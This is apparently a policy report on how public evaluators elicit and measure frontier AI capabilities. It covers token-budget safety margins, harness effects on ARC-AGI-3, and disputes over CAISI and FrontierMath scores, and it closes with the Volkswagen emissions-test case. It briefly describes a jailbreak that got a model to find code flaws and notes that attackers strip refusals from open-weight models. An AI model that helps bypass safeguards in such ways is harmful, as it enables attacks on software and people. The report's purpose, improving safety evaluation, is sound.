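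Other developers may not offer as much, and a company that wants to hide a bad result can refuse. The European Commission can demand access and fine a developer that withholds it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates the safety policy it has published, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. CAISSI works under voluntary agreements, so it would mostly see what companies chose to show it. It could still decline to rely on any score that came without the token budget, the capability curve and a random sample of the transcripts.

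## The case for treating test scores as minimums and watching real use

Even a well-funded test with full access and careful checking can miss a method that someone finds later. Some people therefore think governments should treat each official pre-release score as the least a model can do, adjust it by an estimate of the shortfall, and keep learning about the model while people use it. This is cheaper for a public evaluator than matching developers' own testing, but the estimate may be wrong, and somebody has to notice the problems that appear after release.

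### Adding a safety margin

A safety margin is an allowance for what a test has probably missed. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies' danger thresholds should include one, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

To work out a margin for time horizons, an evaluator tests the same model with its usual token budget and with a much larger one:

margin = horizon at the larger budget / horizon at the usual budget

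For the best models in AISI's hacking tests, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, so the margin is seven. The evaluator can multiply later results from the smaller budget by seven, so an official result of 30 minutes becomes about 3.5 hours. If a government wanted to act when models reached 14 hours, it would act on an official result of 2 hours.

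An evaluator can compare scores at different budgets using one set of runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents that attack and defend computer systems, takes completed runs and calculates what each would have scored if it had stopped at a lower budget. This method can't show what would have happened if a run had continued. The study found almost no gain from extra budget for DeepSeek's V4 Pro on the Cybench hacking challenges, but it had set a low limit for that model, so there was little extra budget to examine.

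A fixed margin becomes too small if newer models gain more from extra tokens, as AISI found they do. At the smaller budget, the horizon might double every 79 days, which is the middle of the reported range. At the larger budget, where the trend is about 60% steeper, it would then double every 49 days. If so, an evaluator that kept using a margin of seven would soon underestimate what newer models can do with the larger budget.

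| Time since the margin was set | Official result (hours) | Official result × 7 (hours) | Result with 50 million tokens (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 months | 4.4 | 31 | 50 |
| 6 months | 9.9 | 69 | 180 |

After six months the correct margin would be about 18, and the corrected figure would be less than 40% of the true one. UK AISI's May 2026 suite had no tasks long enough to confirm the later figures. The trend may also change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. An evaluator should therefore remeasure the margin on at least one leading model every few months.

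The same margin can be far too large for another model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but whose success rate barely improved with a much larger budget. Multiplying this model's result by seven would have credited it with skills it didn't have. A margin based on token budgets also doesn't account for refusals, a poor harness or a lack of fine-tuning.

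One way to limit these errors would be to apply the margin by default and let a developer replace it with results from a longer test. A developer that thought the margin unfair would then have a reason to pay for the more expensive test, and the public evaluator would only have to check it.

### Forecasting expensive results from cheaper runs

An evaluator can also estimate the shortfall from the new model's own results by running the model at a moderate budget, recording how its success rate rises as it uses that budget, and extending the curve to larger budgets. This method relies on AISI's finding that success on its hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget.

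Suppose an evaluator gives a model up to 10 million tokens on each of AISI's 71 short hacking tasks and makes five attempts at each. The model has succeeded in 5% of attempts by 2 million tokens and 17.5% by 10 million. A fivefold increase in tokens therefore added 12.5 points. Going from 10 million to 50 million is another fivefold increase, so the forecast is:

17.5% + 12.5 points = 30%

With 355 attempts, chance alone makes this forecast uncertain by about 7 points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together and the curve may bend.

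At AISI's highest price per token, the cheaper runs would cost at most $4,260, compared with $21,300 for the full test. That saving hardly justifies the extra uncertainty. Forecasting becomes more attractive at 1.25 billion tokens per attempt, where the full test could cost about $530,000. But a forecast from 50 million tokens would then have to extend the curve 25-fold.

Long tasks are harder to forecast. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator that stopped at 10 million and counted only completed attacks would have forecast a success rate of zero. It would do better to plot how many of the 32 steps the model reached. It should also check why a curve has levelled off, since McFadyen and colleagues warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a limit on time or turns can produce a false plateau.

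AISI is developing forecasting methods, but still considers it an open question whether results from cheap runs can predict results from expensive ones. For now, a forecast is most useful for choosing which models need the full test.

### Learning from a model in use

After release, a model's many users try far more methods than any evaluator could. A developer that hosts its model can search usage records for misuse, while victims and researchers can report incidents. The evaluator then finds out which prompts, tools and budget the user had, and tries the same method on its own tests. If the score rises, the increase directly measures what the original test missed. The evaluator can adopt the method for future tests and increase its margin. Regulators have tried a similar approach with car emissions, using data from the road to check laboratory results.

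US export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026, apparently because of a discovery made after release. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after CAISI researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

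Riegler and colleagues argue that the two sides had no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what other models could already do. An incident report should therefore compare the jailbroken model with other available tools. Otherwise officials can't tell whether the original test missed something important.

Public evidence about misuse is also thin. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require reports of harmful events, build early warning systems, and protect researchers and whistleblowers.

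### The argument for resilience

Governments also need to be able to act on what they learn. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk focused on finding harmful capabilities and controlling access to them, and proposed that society also learn to adapt.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put this idea at the centre of a new research organisation, STABL. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of societal change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capabilities. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms. They also favour a broad range of defences, with resilience, "the most neglected component today", becoming central and making models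 behave as intended only one part.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when an attacker has one. They also plan to run frequent tests on long, messy tasks to find the upper limits of what AI can do.

Kapoor and Narayanan give practical examples in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). When worms began spreading across the internet, defenders responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Schools, hospitals and power grids now need similar help against AI-assisted attacks. In biology, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, whether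 or not the attacker uses AI.

Unlike a safety margin, these defences help even if evaluators have badly misjudged the model. But they require many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming", and that restricting a few companies is easier because the executive can do it alone. A government that relaxed its testing because it expected to build resilience, and then failed to build it, would have weaker testing without the resilience to make up for it.

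### Matching the test to likely attackers

Evaluators can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in the hands of a real attacker. To avoid this, they can decide which attackers they are worried about and give the model only what those attackers could obtain. McFadyen and colleagues suggest reading both ends of the capability curve. Results at large budgets indicate what rich attackers could do, and results at small budgets indicate what poorer ones could.

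Cost does little to limit hacking. A run of up to 50 million tokens costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, so an attacker would pay about $33 per success. At 1.25 billion tokens, an attempt costs $1,500 and succeeds 55% of the time, or about $2,700 per success. Many criminal groups could afford that, so correcting for a test's small token budget is reasonable even when the concern is ordinary crime.

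Skill may be a stronger limit. Riegler and colleagues built tools by hand around a very small model, and the combination found all nine flaws they had planted in a piece of software. Without the tools, the model found none that a crash test could confirm. An evaluator that used such a system would measure its own engineers' work as well as the model. Few amateurs could build the same system, but they could download the tools once someone published them.

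Attackers also can't normally use a closed model with its safeguards off, as evaluators sometimes do. But this protection may not last long. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested for hacking, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so testing a closed model without safeguards gives a fair guide to the capabilities many attackers could have about half a year later.

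A high score may also overstate the harm. Riegler and colleagues had one AI model judge whether another had given in to harmful requests. The judge often counted refusals as successes. For one older model, a person read the supposed successes and found that none contained usable harmful content. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by checking whether the answers would work. It is much harder to learn whether a person could carry out the instructions.

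### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety filters.

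The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and more reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

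Participants also struggled to get good help from the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A test in which experts prompt the model would not have revealed these problems.

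The result is still weak evidence that AI gives novices no help. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

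The models are also out of date. Most participants' work relied on models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in August. Developers have since released several generations of better models, and people have had more practice with them. The trial also provided a working laboratory and simplified some steps, so it did not test whether novices could obtain materials or complete the whole process. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst-case risk. The trial is good evidence that a high score on written biology questions can overstate what novices achieve, but officials need new trials to know how much today's models help.

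### Whether learning after release comes too late

For the most severe harms, a government may not get a second chance. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries gradually became safer by learning from accidents, whereas a biological attack could be irreversible or global. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues for building layers of defence before anyone has demonstrated an effective AI-enabled bioweapon.

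A lack of incidents is also poor evidence that a rare danger is absent. Suppose a model would lead to one biological attack every two years on average. If attacks happened at random, there would still be a 37% chance of none in the first two years. Evidence from use is far more informative about hacking, where incidents are much more common and victims can often recover.

Resilience partly answers the objection, because governments can build most of it in advance. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention with systems for detecting an outbreak, tracing who caused it and responding. Such systems could limit the damage from an attack that no AI test had predicted. They would not prevent the first deaths, so evaluators still have to test models for biological dangers before release.

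Learning after release also assumes that someone can withdraw or fix the model, which nobody can do once people have downloaded its weights. Governments can restrict hosted models, however. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns developers that the US government can suspend their main products with little notice, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's availability if necessary.

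Defenders have some time to learn from closed models before open ones catch up. If attackers misuse a closed model in January, defenders may have until May or August before an open model has similar skills. That may be long enough to fix a known software flaw, but probably not to fund and build a national system for detecting outbreaks. The delay is also shrinking; UK AISI had earlier measured it at six to ten months.

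Before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model, an evaluator should test the model using long runs, fine-tuning and a version that doesn't refuse requests, then add a generous margin to the results. A smaller margin is easier to justify for a hosted model with good monitoring, because the developer can still withdraw it.

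## Why developers and outsiders get different scores for the same model

Supporters of more funding and supporters of wider access disagree about why public evaluators get lower scores than developers. If the main cause is a small token budget, governments can fix it by paying for more tokens. If it is a poor harness, evaluators need either the developer's methods or engineers with enough time to invent equally good ones. Scores can also differ because testers used different versions of the model, asked different questions or treated refusals differently, so anyone who wants to compare scores fairly has to check for those differences too.

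### The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games

The clearest comparison comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that makes reasoning tests for AI. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, launched in March 2026, puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle games without explaining the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number people needed to win, so a model that wins by slow trial and error scores poorly.

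OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which surprised the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of discarding old history, as it does in its own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

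The two settings therefore added 25 points. The other 5.5 points between OpenAI's best result and the official 7.8% arose because the official score came from a hidden set of games. A lower score on the hidden games is odd, because ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects models to do better on the hidden ones, though it tolerates differences of up to 15 points.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize confirmed the effect when it tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long histories, including preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses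 at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
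| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Even with reasoning turned off, the adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points and cost less than any Standard run. Across the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Spending more on the Standard harness would have been a poor way to close this gap.

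Extra reasoning did help in the Standard harness, however. The whole difference between low effort in the Standard harness and maximum effort in the adapter is 81.1 points, and it splits as follows:

total gap = harness alone + effort alone + interaction

81.1 = 80.5 + 45.2 − 44.6

The interaction is negative because the two improvements overlap. More thinking partly makes up for lost memory, and a model that keeps its memory has little to gain from more thinking, especially since its score is already near 100%. We therefore can't attribute a fixed share of the gap to the harness, but the table shows that the Standard harness was still 36 points behind at maximum effort.

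ARC Prize ran each combination once, so differences of a point or two in the adapter column mean little. Its scoring also probably exaggerates the value of memory compared with a hacking test, because an attacker who eventually gets in doesn't care much how many commands it took.

The gain from the adapter varies a lot between models. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in both harnesses, and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 97.7% for Fable 5.2, presumably with the adapter.

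| Model | Standard | Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 31 points in the Standard harness, but the two are level with the adapter. A comparison that uses the same harness for every model can be unfair to a model whose developer trained it to work differently.

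Changing the harness between tests can also exaggerate progress. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September. If the Standard harness stayed the same over the summer, about 55 points of the 92-point gain came from the better model and about 37 from the better harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* similarly criticizes how OpenAI promoted the 99.9% score.

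ARC Prize needed to know which settings mattered, but it didn't need privileged access to the model, because the adapter uses features that OpenAI sells to any customer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said the two organisations had gone back and forth over how best to test OpenAI's models, particularly with compaction. This supports the least expensive version of the access view, since a conversation with the right engineer could have been worth more than tens of thousands of dollars in tokens.

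Money still mattered, because each of Astra's twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. A tester that kept to that limit could not have completed any of them.

### Outsiders who built their own harness

Outsiders can also find good methods without the developer's help. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that it raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from an official 30.2% to 99.95%. Strands Agents has a product to promote, and it presumably used the public games, because ARC Prize doesn't release the hidden ones. But easier games are unlikely to explain the 70-point gain, since ARC Prize thinks the public set is harder than the hidden one.

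A competition that ARC Prize ran on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, gives better evidence, because entrants had to work offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model from the Qwen family, compressed to run on a single graphics card. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard in a nine-hour run. Each agent tested its ideas about a game in short bursts of moves. It saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which it could still read after its working history filled up. These files do much the same job as the settings that OpenAI turned on.

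OpenAI got its improvement by turning on two settings, while Frieder attributes the contest score to many separate choices in design, training and the software that ran the model, none of them decisive. The difference in effort makes sense if OpenAI had already trained its model to work from preserved reasoning, whereas Frieder had to build a memory system around a model small enough for the contest's hardware.

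An evaluator can sometimes replace the developer's methods with its own engineering, but this takes time. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams entered ARC Prize's two Kaggle contests in 2026, and the organisers awarded nearly $1 million in prizes. Those teams had months to work, while a public evaluator testing a new model often has a week or two and a few engineers.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

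The causes are hard to separate afterwards, as in an older dispute over OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. The released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness or more computing power. The question set had also changed, from 180 problems to the 290 that Epoch AI used. OpenAI had also released a different version of o3 from the one it first announced, and said it had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's original chart included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's, which suggests that computing power explained a good part of the gap. But at least three things had changed at once, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much of the gap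 was due to computing power.

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of its problems, so some people suspected that it had trained its models on them. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to, and that Epoch was preparing a set of problems OpenAI couldn't see. The test has since become too easy for the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

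NIST's list of CAISI's work on Chinese models, which already covered V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, now includes GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. These models have open weights, so access isn't the problem, but CAISI's tests may not bring out their best performance.

CAISI also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the SWE-Bench Verified repairs, where V4 Pro had scored about 74% in CAISI's test and 80.6% in DeepSeek's. Opus 4.6 scored 79%. Anthropic's own figure, which *Frontier Lag* cites, is 80.8%, averaged over 25 trials. The two models are practically tied on the developers' figures but five points apart on CAISI's. CAISI's set-up lowered the American model's score by about two points and the Chinese model's by about seven.

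That extra loss of five points barely exceeds what chance could produce, because each of CAISI's scores has an error of nearly three points. If the effect is real, V4 Pro may need more tokens to finish a repair and so hit CAISI's cap more often. DeepSeek's harness may also suit its model particularly well, or DeepSeek may have tuned its methods to this benchmark more than Anthropic did.

CAISI ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings for temperature, context length and maximum thinking, and for preserving the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards that reasoning, so preserving it may be one reason CAISI's shortfall was seven points rather than thirty.

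Most of the argument over CAISI's report was about its choice of tests. V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular online thread that called the report a "hit piece" because CAISI had chosen non-public tests. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on some of CAISI's benchmarks.

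| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Uses CAISI's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | No |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | No |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | No |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% | Yes |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | Yes |
| PortBench (translating software) | 44% | 60% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, hidden set (visual puzzles) | 46% | 63% | Presumably not |

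V4 Pro does well on science and mathematics and badly on hacking, translating software and visual puzzles. CAISI's simple agent may explain some of the shortfall in hacking and translation. It probably can't explain the 17-point shortfall on ARC-AGI-2, where a model is normally just given a puzzle and returns an answer.

CAISI's method of combining the benchmarks allows a rough check on how much the agent could matter. It gives each model a capability level θ and each question a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance of success as:

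P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then puts capability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Raising a success rate from 73.6% to 80.6% multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which equals roughly 70 points. If CAISI's set-up had lowered V4 Pro's score by that much on every benchmark, including those that need no agent, correcting for it would raise the model to about 870, still well behind Opus 4.6.

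The critics have a stronger point about transparency. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI's mission includes assessing the systems of rival countries. But CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. Keeping the questions private also makes it harder for developers to train on them. CAISI could answer much of the criticism by letting an independent group check PortBench under a confidentiality agreement.

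CAISI could also follow ARC Prize and publish two scores for each model. A common harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, and a harness adapted to the model gives a better idea of what it can do. For the Chinese models, producing the second score would mainly take staff time.

### What separates the scores

Changes to the model itself can shift its score by as much as the gap on SWE-Bench Verified. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in September 2026, and a version with the same name dated October at 78.1%. Two testers could therefore report scores for "V4.1 Flash" that differ by about five points, even if both elicited the model well.

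Refusals could affect scores on a hacking test more than anything else, though they matter little in puzzle games or software repair. OpenAI switched off GPT-6 Astra's production safeguards before testing it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. The safeguards would presumably block many of the same attempts by an evaluator with an ordinary account, and a larger token budget wouldn't change that.

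The table splits the paired results as far as the published details allow.

| Model and test | Gap (points) | Token budget | Harness | Version | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 37 | Adapter used fewer tokens | Main cause | Same | Same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 | 30.5 | OpenAI used fewer tokens | 25 points | Apparently same | 5.5 points |
| o3, FrontierMath | At least 15 | Probably important | Possible | Different | Different |
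| V4 Pro, SWE-Bench Verified | 7 | Likely | Likely | Apparently same | Same |

The harness explanation has the best evidence, but most of it comes from one set of games. The funding explanation has good evidence too, because bigger budgets produced large gains within one harness in AISI's hacking tests. The FrontierMath and SWE-Bench cases can't separate the two effects, because the testers changed harness and budget together.

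### Academic tests of older models

University researchers are also outsiders, and their published results lag behind the best models partly because the researchers test old ones. *Frontier Lag*, a September 2026 audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, searched 112,303 records of papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026. It found 18,574 that tested a named language model in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning.

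For 12,668 of these, the audit could compare the model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. It used Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The typical paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones grew by about four points a year.

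The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available said when the researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date for most of the others. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the typical gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates inflate the main result, or researchers who report their methods carefully also tend to use newer models. The search also missed perhaps 40% of the papers in the two subject categories that the audit checked.

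Missing details about the set-up are a more direct problem for elicitation. Only 21.2% of the 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode said whether it was on. Yet about half of the abstracts in the audit drew conclusions about AI in general. An official who reads that "AI" failed at a task often can't tell whether a current model with tools and reasoning would fail too.

The audit also illustrates how small losses add up. If nine features of a test set-up each preserved 90% of a model's ability, and acted independently, only 39% would remain:

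0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

The audit's 12% figure is based on factors from published comparisons. It is a poor estimate of the elicitation gap, as Gringras and Salahshoor largely acknowledge, because the features can compensate for one another and four of the comparisons also changed the model. For example, the harness factor also includes a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older 3.5 Sonnet.

Public evaluators mostly avoid the main problem the audit found. CAISI, for example, tested V4 Pro soon after its release and with maximum reasoning. Researchers could do the same fairly cheaply. The audit recommends that funders pay for access to current models and require authors to report their settings.

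### Better elicitation or tuning to the test

A developer's higher score is useful evidence of capability only if the method would also work outside the test. According to The Decoder, Chollet's rule for ARC-AGI-3 allows testers to use general settings available to all customers if they report the settings and the cost. They may not use a harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format.

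Hidden questions are the best check on whether a gain comes from real elicitation. The settings that OpenAI first tried on the public games also worked when ARC Prize used them on games OpenAI hadn't seen, so the adapter's gain looks like real elicitation. A harness that researchers at Duke University built around a few public games had more mixed results. In its technical report, ARC Prize found that the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

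New questions help when hidden ones might have leaked. OpenAI worried that its models had already seen the old software flaws in public hacking benchmarks, so it built a new test from flaws that came to light between June and August 2026. If a model scores well on old flaws and badly on new ones, its high score probably reflects memory.

CAISI could apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek by running V4 Pro on PortBench with DeepSeek's harness and token allowance. If the score rises by about as much as it does on SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek's methods are better in general. If it stays near 44%, DeepSeek has probably tuned its methods to public software repair problems.

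But Chollet's rule is too strict for tests of dangerous abilities. A criminal can build a harness to break into one particular kind of network, and won't care whether it works on anything else. An evaluator should therefore count a specialised hacking harness as fair elicitation if it contains no answers to the test and an attacker could plausibly build it.

### Varying the budget and the harness separately

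ARC Prize's runs with Astra come closest to the experiment that would settle the question, but reasoning effort isn't the same as a token budget, and the adapter's scores were too close to 100% to show what more computing power would add. A better experiment would test one model, with its safeguards off, on difficult hacking tasks.

AISI could test a model on its 71 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It would use three harnesses: a simple agent, the developer's own harness, and one that two AISI engineers had spent four weeks adapting to the model on separate practice tasks. The model version, tasks and scoring would stay the same. AISI could calculate scores at smaller token budgets from the same runs, as long as the harness didn't show the model how many tokens it had left.

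That makes 1,065 runs, which would cost about $10,650 at the average price in AISI's March study and about $64,000 at the highest. The engineers' time would cost about another $54,000 at IFP's rate. AISI should add the 32-step network attack, because a model's memory probably matters most on long tasks.

Suppose the developer's harness adds g points at every budget, and each doubling of the budget adds k points. An evaluator with the simple agent would then need this many times the developer's tokens to match its score:

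2^(g / k)

In AISI's example, k is about 5.4 points per doubling of tokens. An evaluator could make up for lacking a harness worth 10 points by using about 3.6 times as many tokens, which is affordable. Making up for a harness worth 30 points would take 47 times as many, raising the cost of a $10 run to about $470. Across 355 runs, that comes to roughly $167,000 for one model, and the simple agent's score might level off long before it has used that many tokens.

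If the simple agent matches the developer's harness at a reasonable price, public evaluators mainly need computing power. If only AISI's adapted harness does, they should spend the money on engineers and ask for more time with each model. If the developer's harness far outperforms both at every budget, no realistic increase in funding would replace it, and governments should require access to it before relying on the test.

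## Whether a small tester can catch what official vehicle tests miss

Car makers know their products better than regulators do and spend far more on testing them. Yet in 2013 a university laboratory with a contract worth less than $70,000 measured pollution from Volkswagen diesels that official tests had missed for years. The case is useful evidence on whether an outside tester needs a budget close to a developer's, though testing a car differs from testing an AI model in several ways.

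### How regulators approve a car

In the EU, a vehicle maker applies to one national authority for type approval. A test company designated by that authority runs the tests or watches the maker run them. Once granted, the approval is valid in every member state. The US relies more on the maker, which runs the tests itself and sends the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA issues a certificate for each "test group", a set of models with similar engines and emission controls.

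Before 2015, both systems measured car emissions on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place while instruments collect its exhaust. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), a report by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, describes the procedure. Regulations fix the car's speed at each moment of the test, and the main US test, which simulates city driving, lasts 1,874 seconds. The EPA had added four other tests since 1972, covering conditions such as cold weather and aggressive driving. A fixed schedule makes results comparable, but it also lets carmakers know exactly what the regulator will do.

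The EPA repeats the tests on about 15% of test groups, according to TransportPolicy.net's *US: Compliance and Enforcement*. It chooses two-thirds of these at random and the rest for a reason, such as new technology or results close to the legal limit. EPA staff also borrow about 150 cars a year from private owners to see how well the cars' emission controls have lasted.

Spot checks like these can work well against ordinary faults. Suppose the EPA repeats a share r of the tests, and each repeat of a faulty group has a chance d of exposing the fault. If a maker certifies n faulty groups, the chance of catching at least one is:

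1 − (1 − r × d)ⁿ

If the EPA repeats 15% of tests (r = 15%) and a repeat always exposes the fault (d = 1), it has a 90% chance of catching a maker with 14 faulty groups. But if the fault never appears in the standard test, as Volkswagen designed its cars to ensure, d is zero and the EPA would catch nothing even if it repeated every test.

### The West Virginia study

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, did not suspect Volkswagen when it commissioned the study. European Commission scientists had found that, on the road, diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The US had stricter limits and stronger regulators, so the ICCT expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe, its researcher John German recalls in the University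 of Michigan's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen*.

The ICCT hired West Virginia University's Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines and Emissions. The center's researchers report in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) that the award was $69,387, about a third of the $193,662 they had proposed for a study with several options. Press reports often put it at about $50,000.

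The team planned to drive in the eastern US but couldn't find diesel cars to rent there, according to WVU Magazine. It moved the study to southern California, where it found a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air quality regulator, had a laboratory nearby and tested the two Volkswagens on its rollers.

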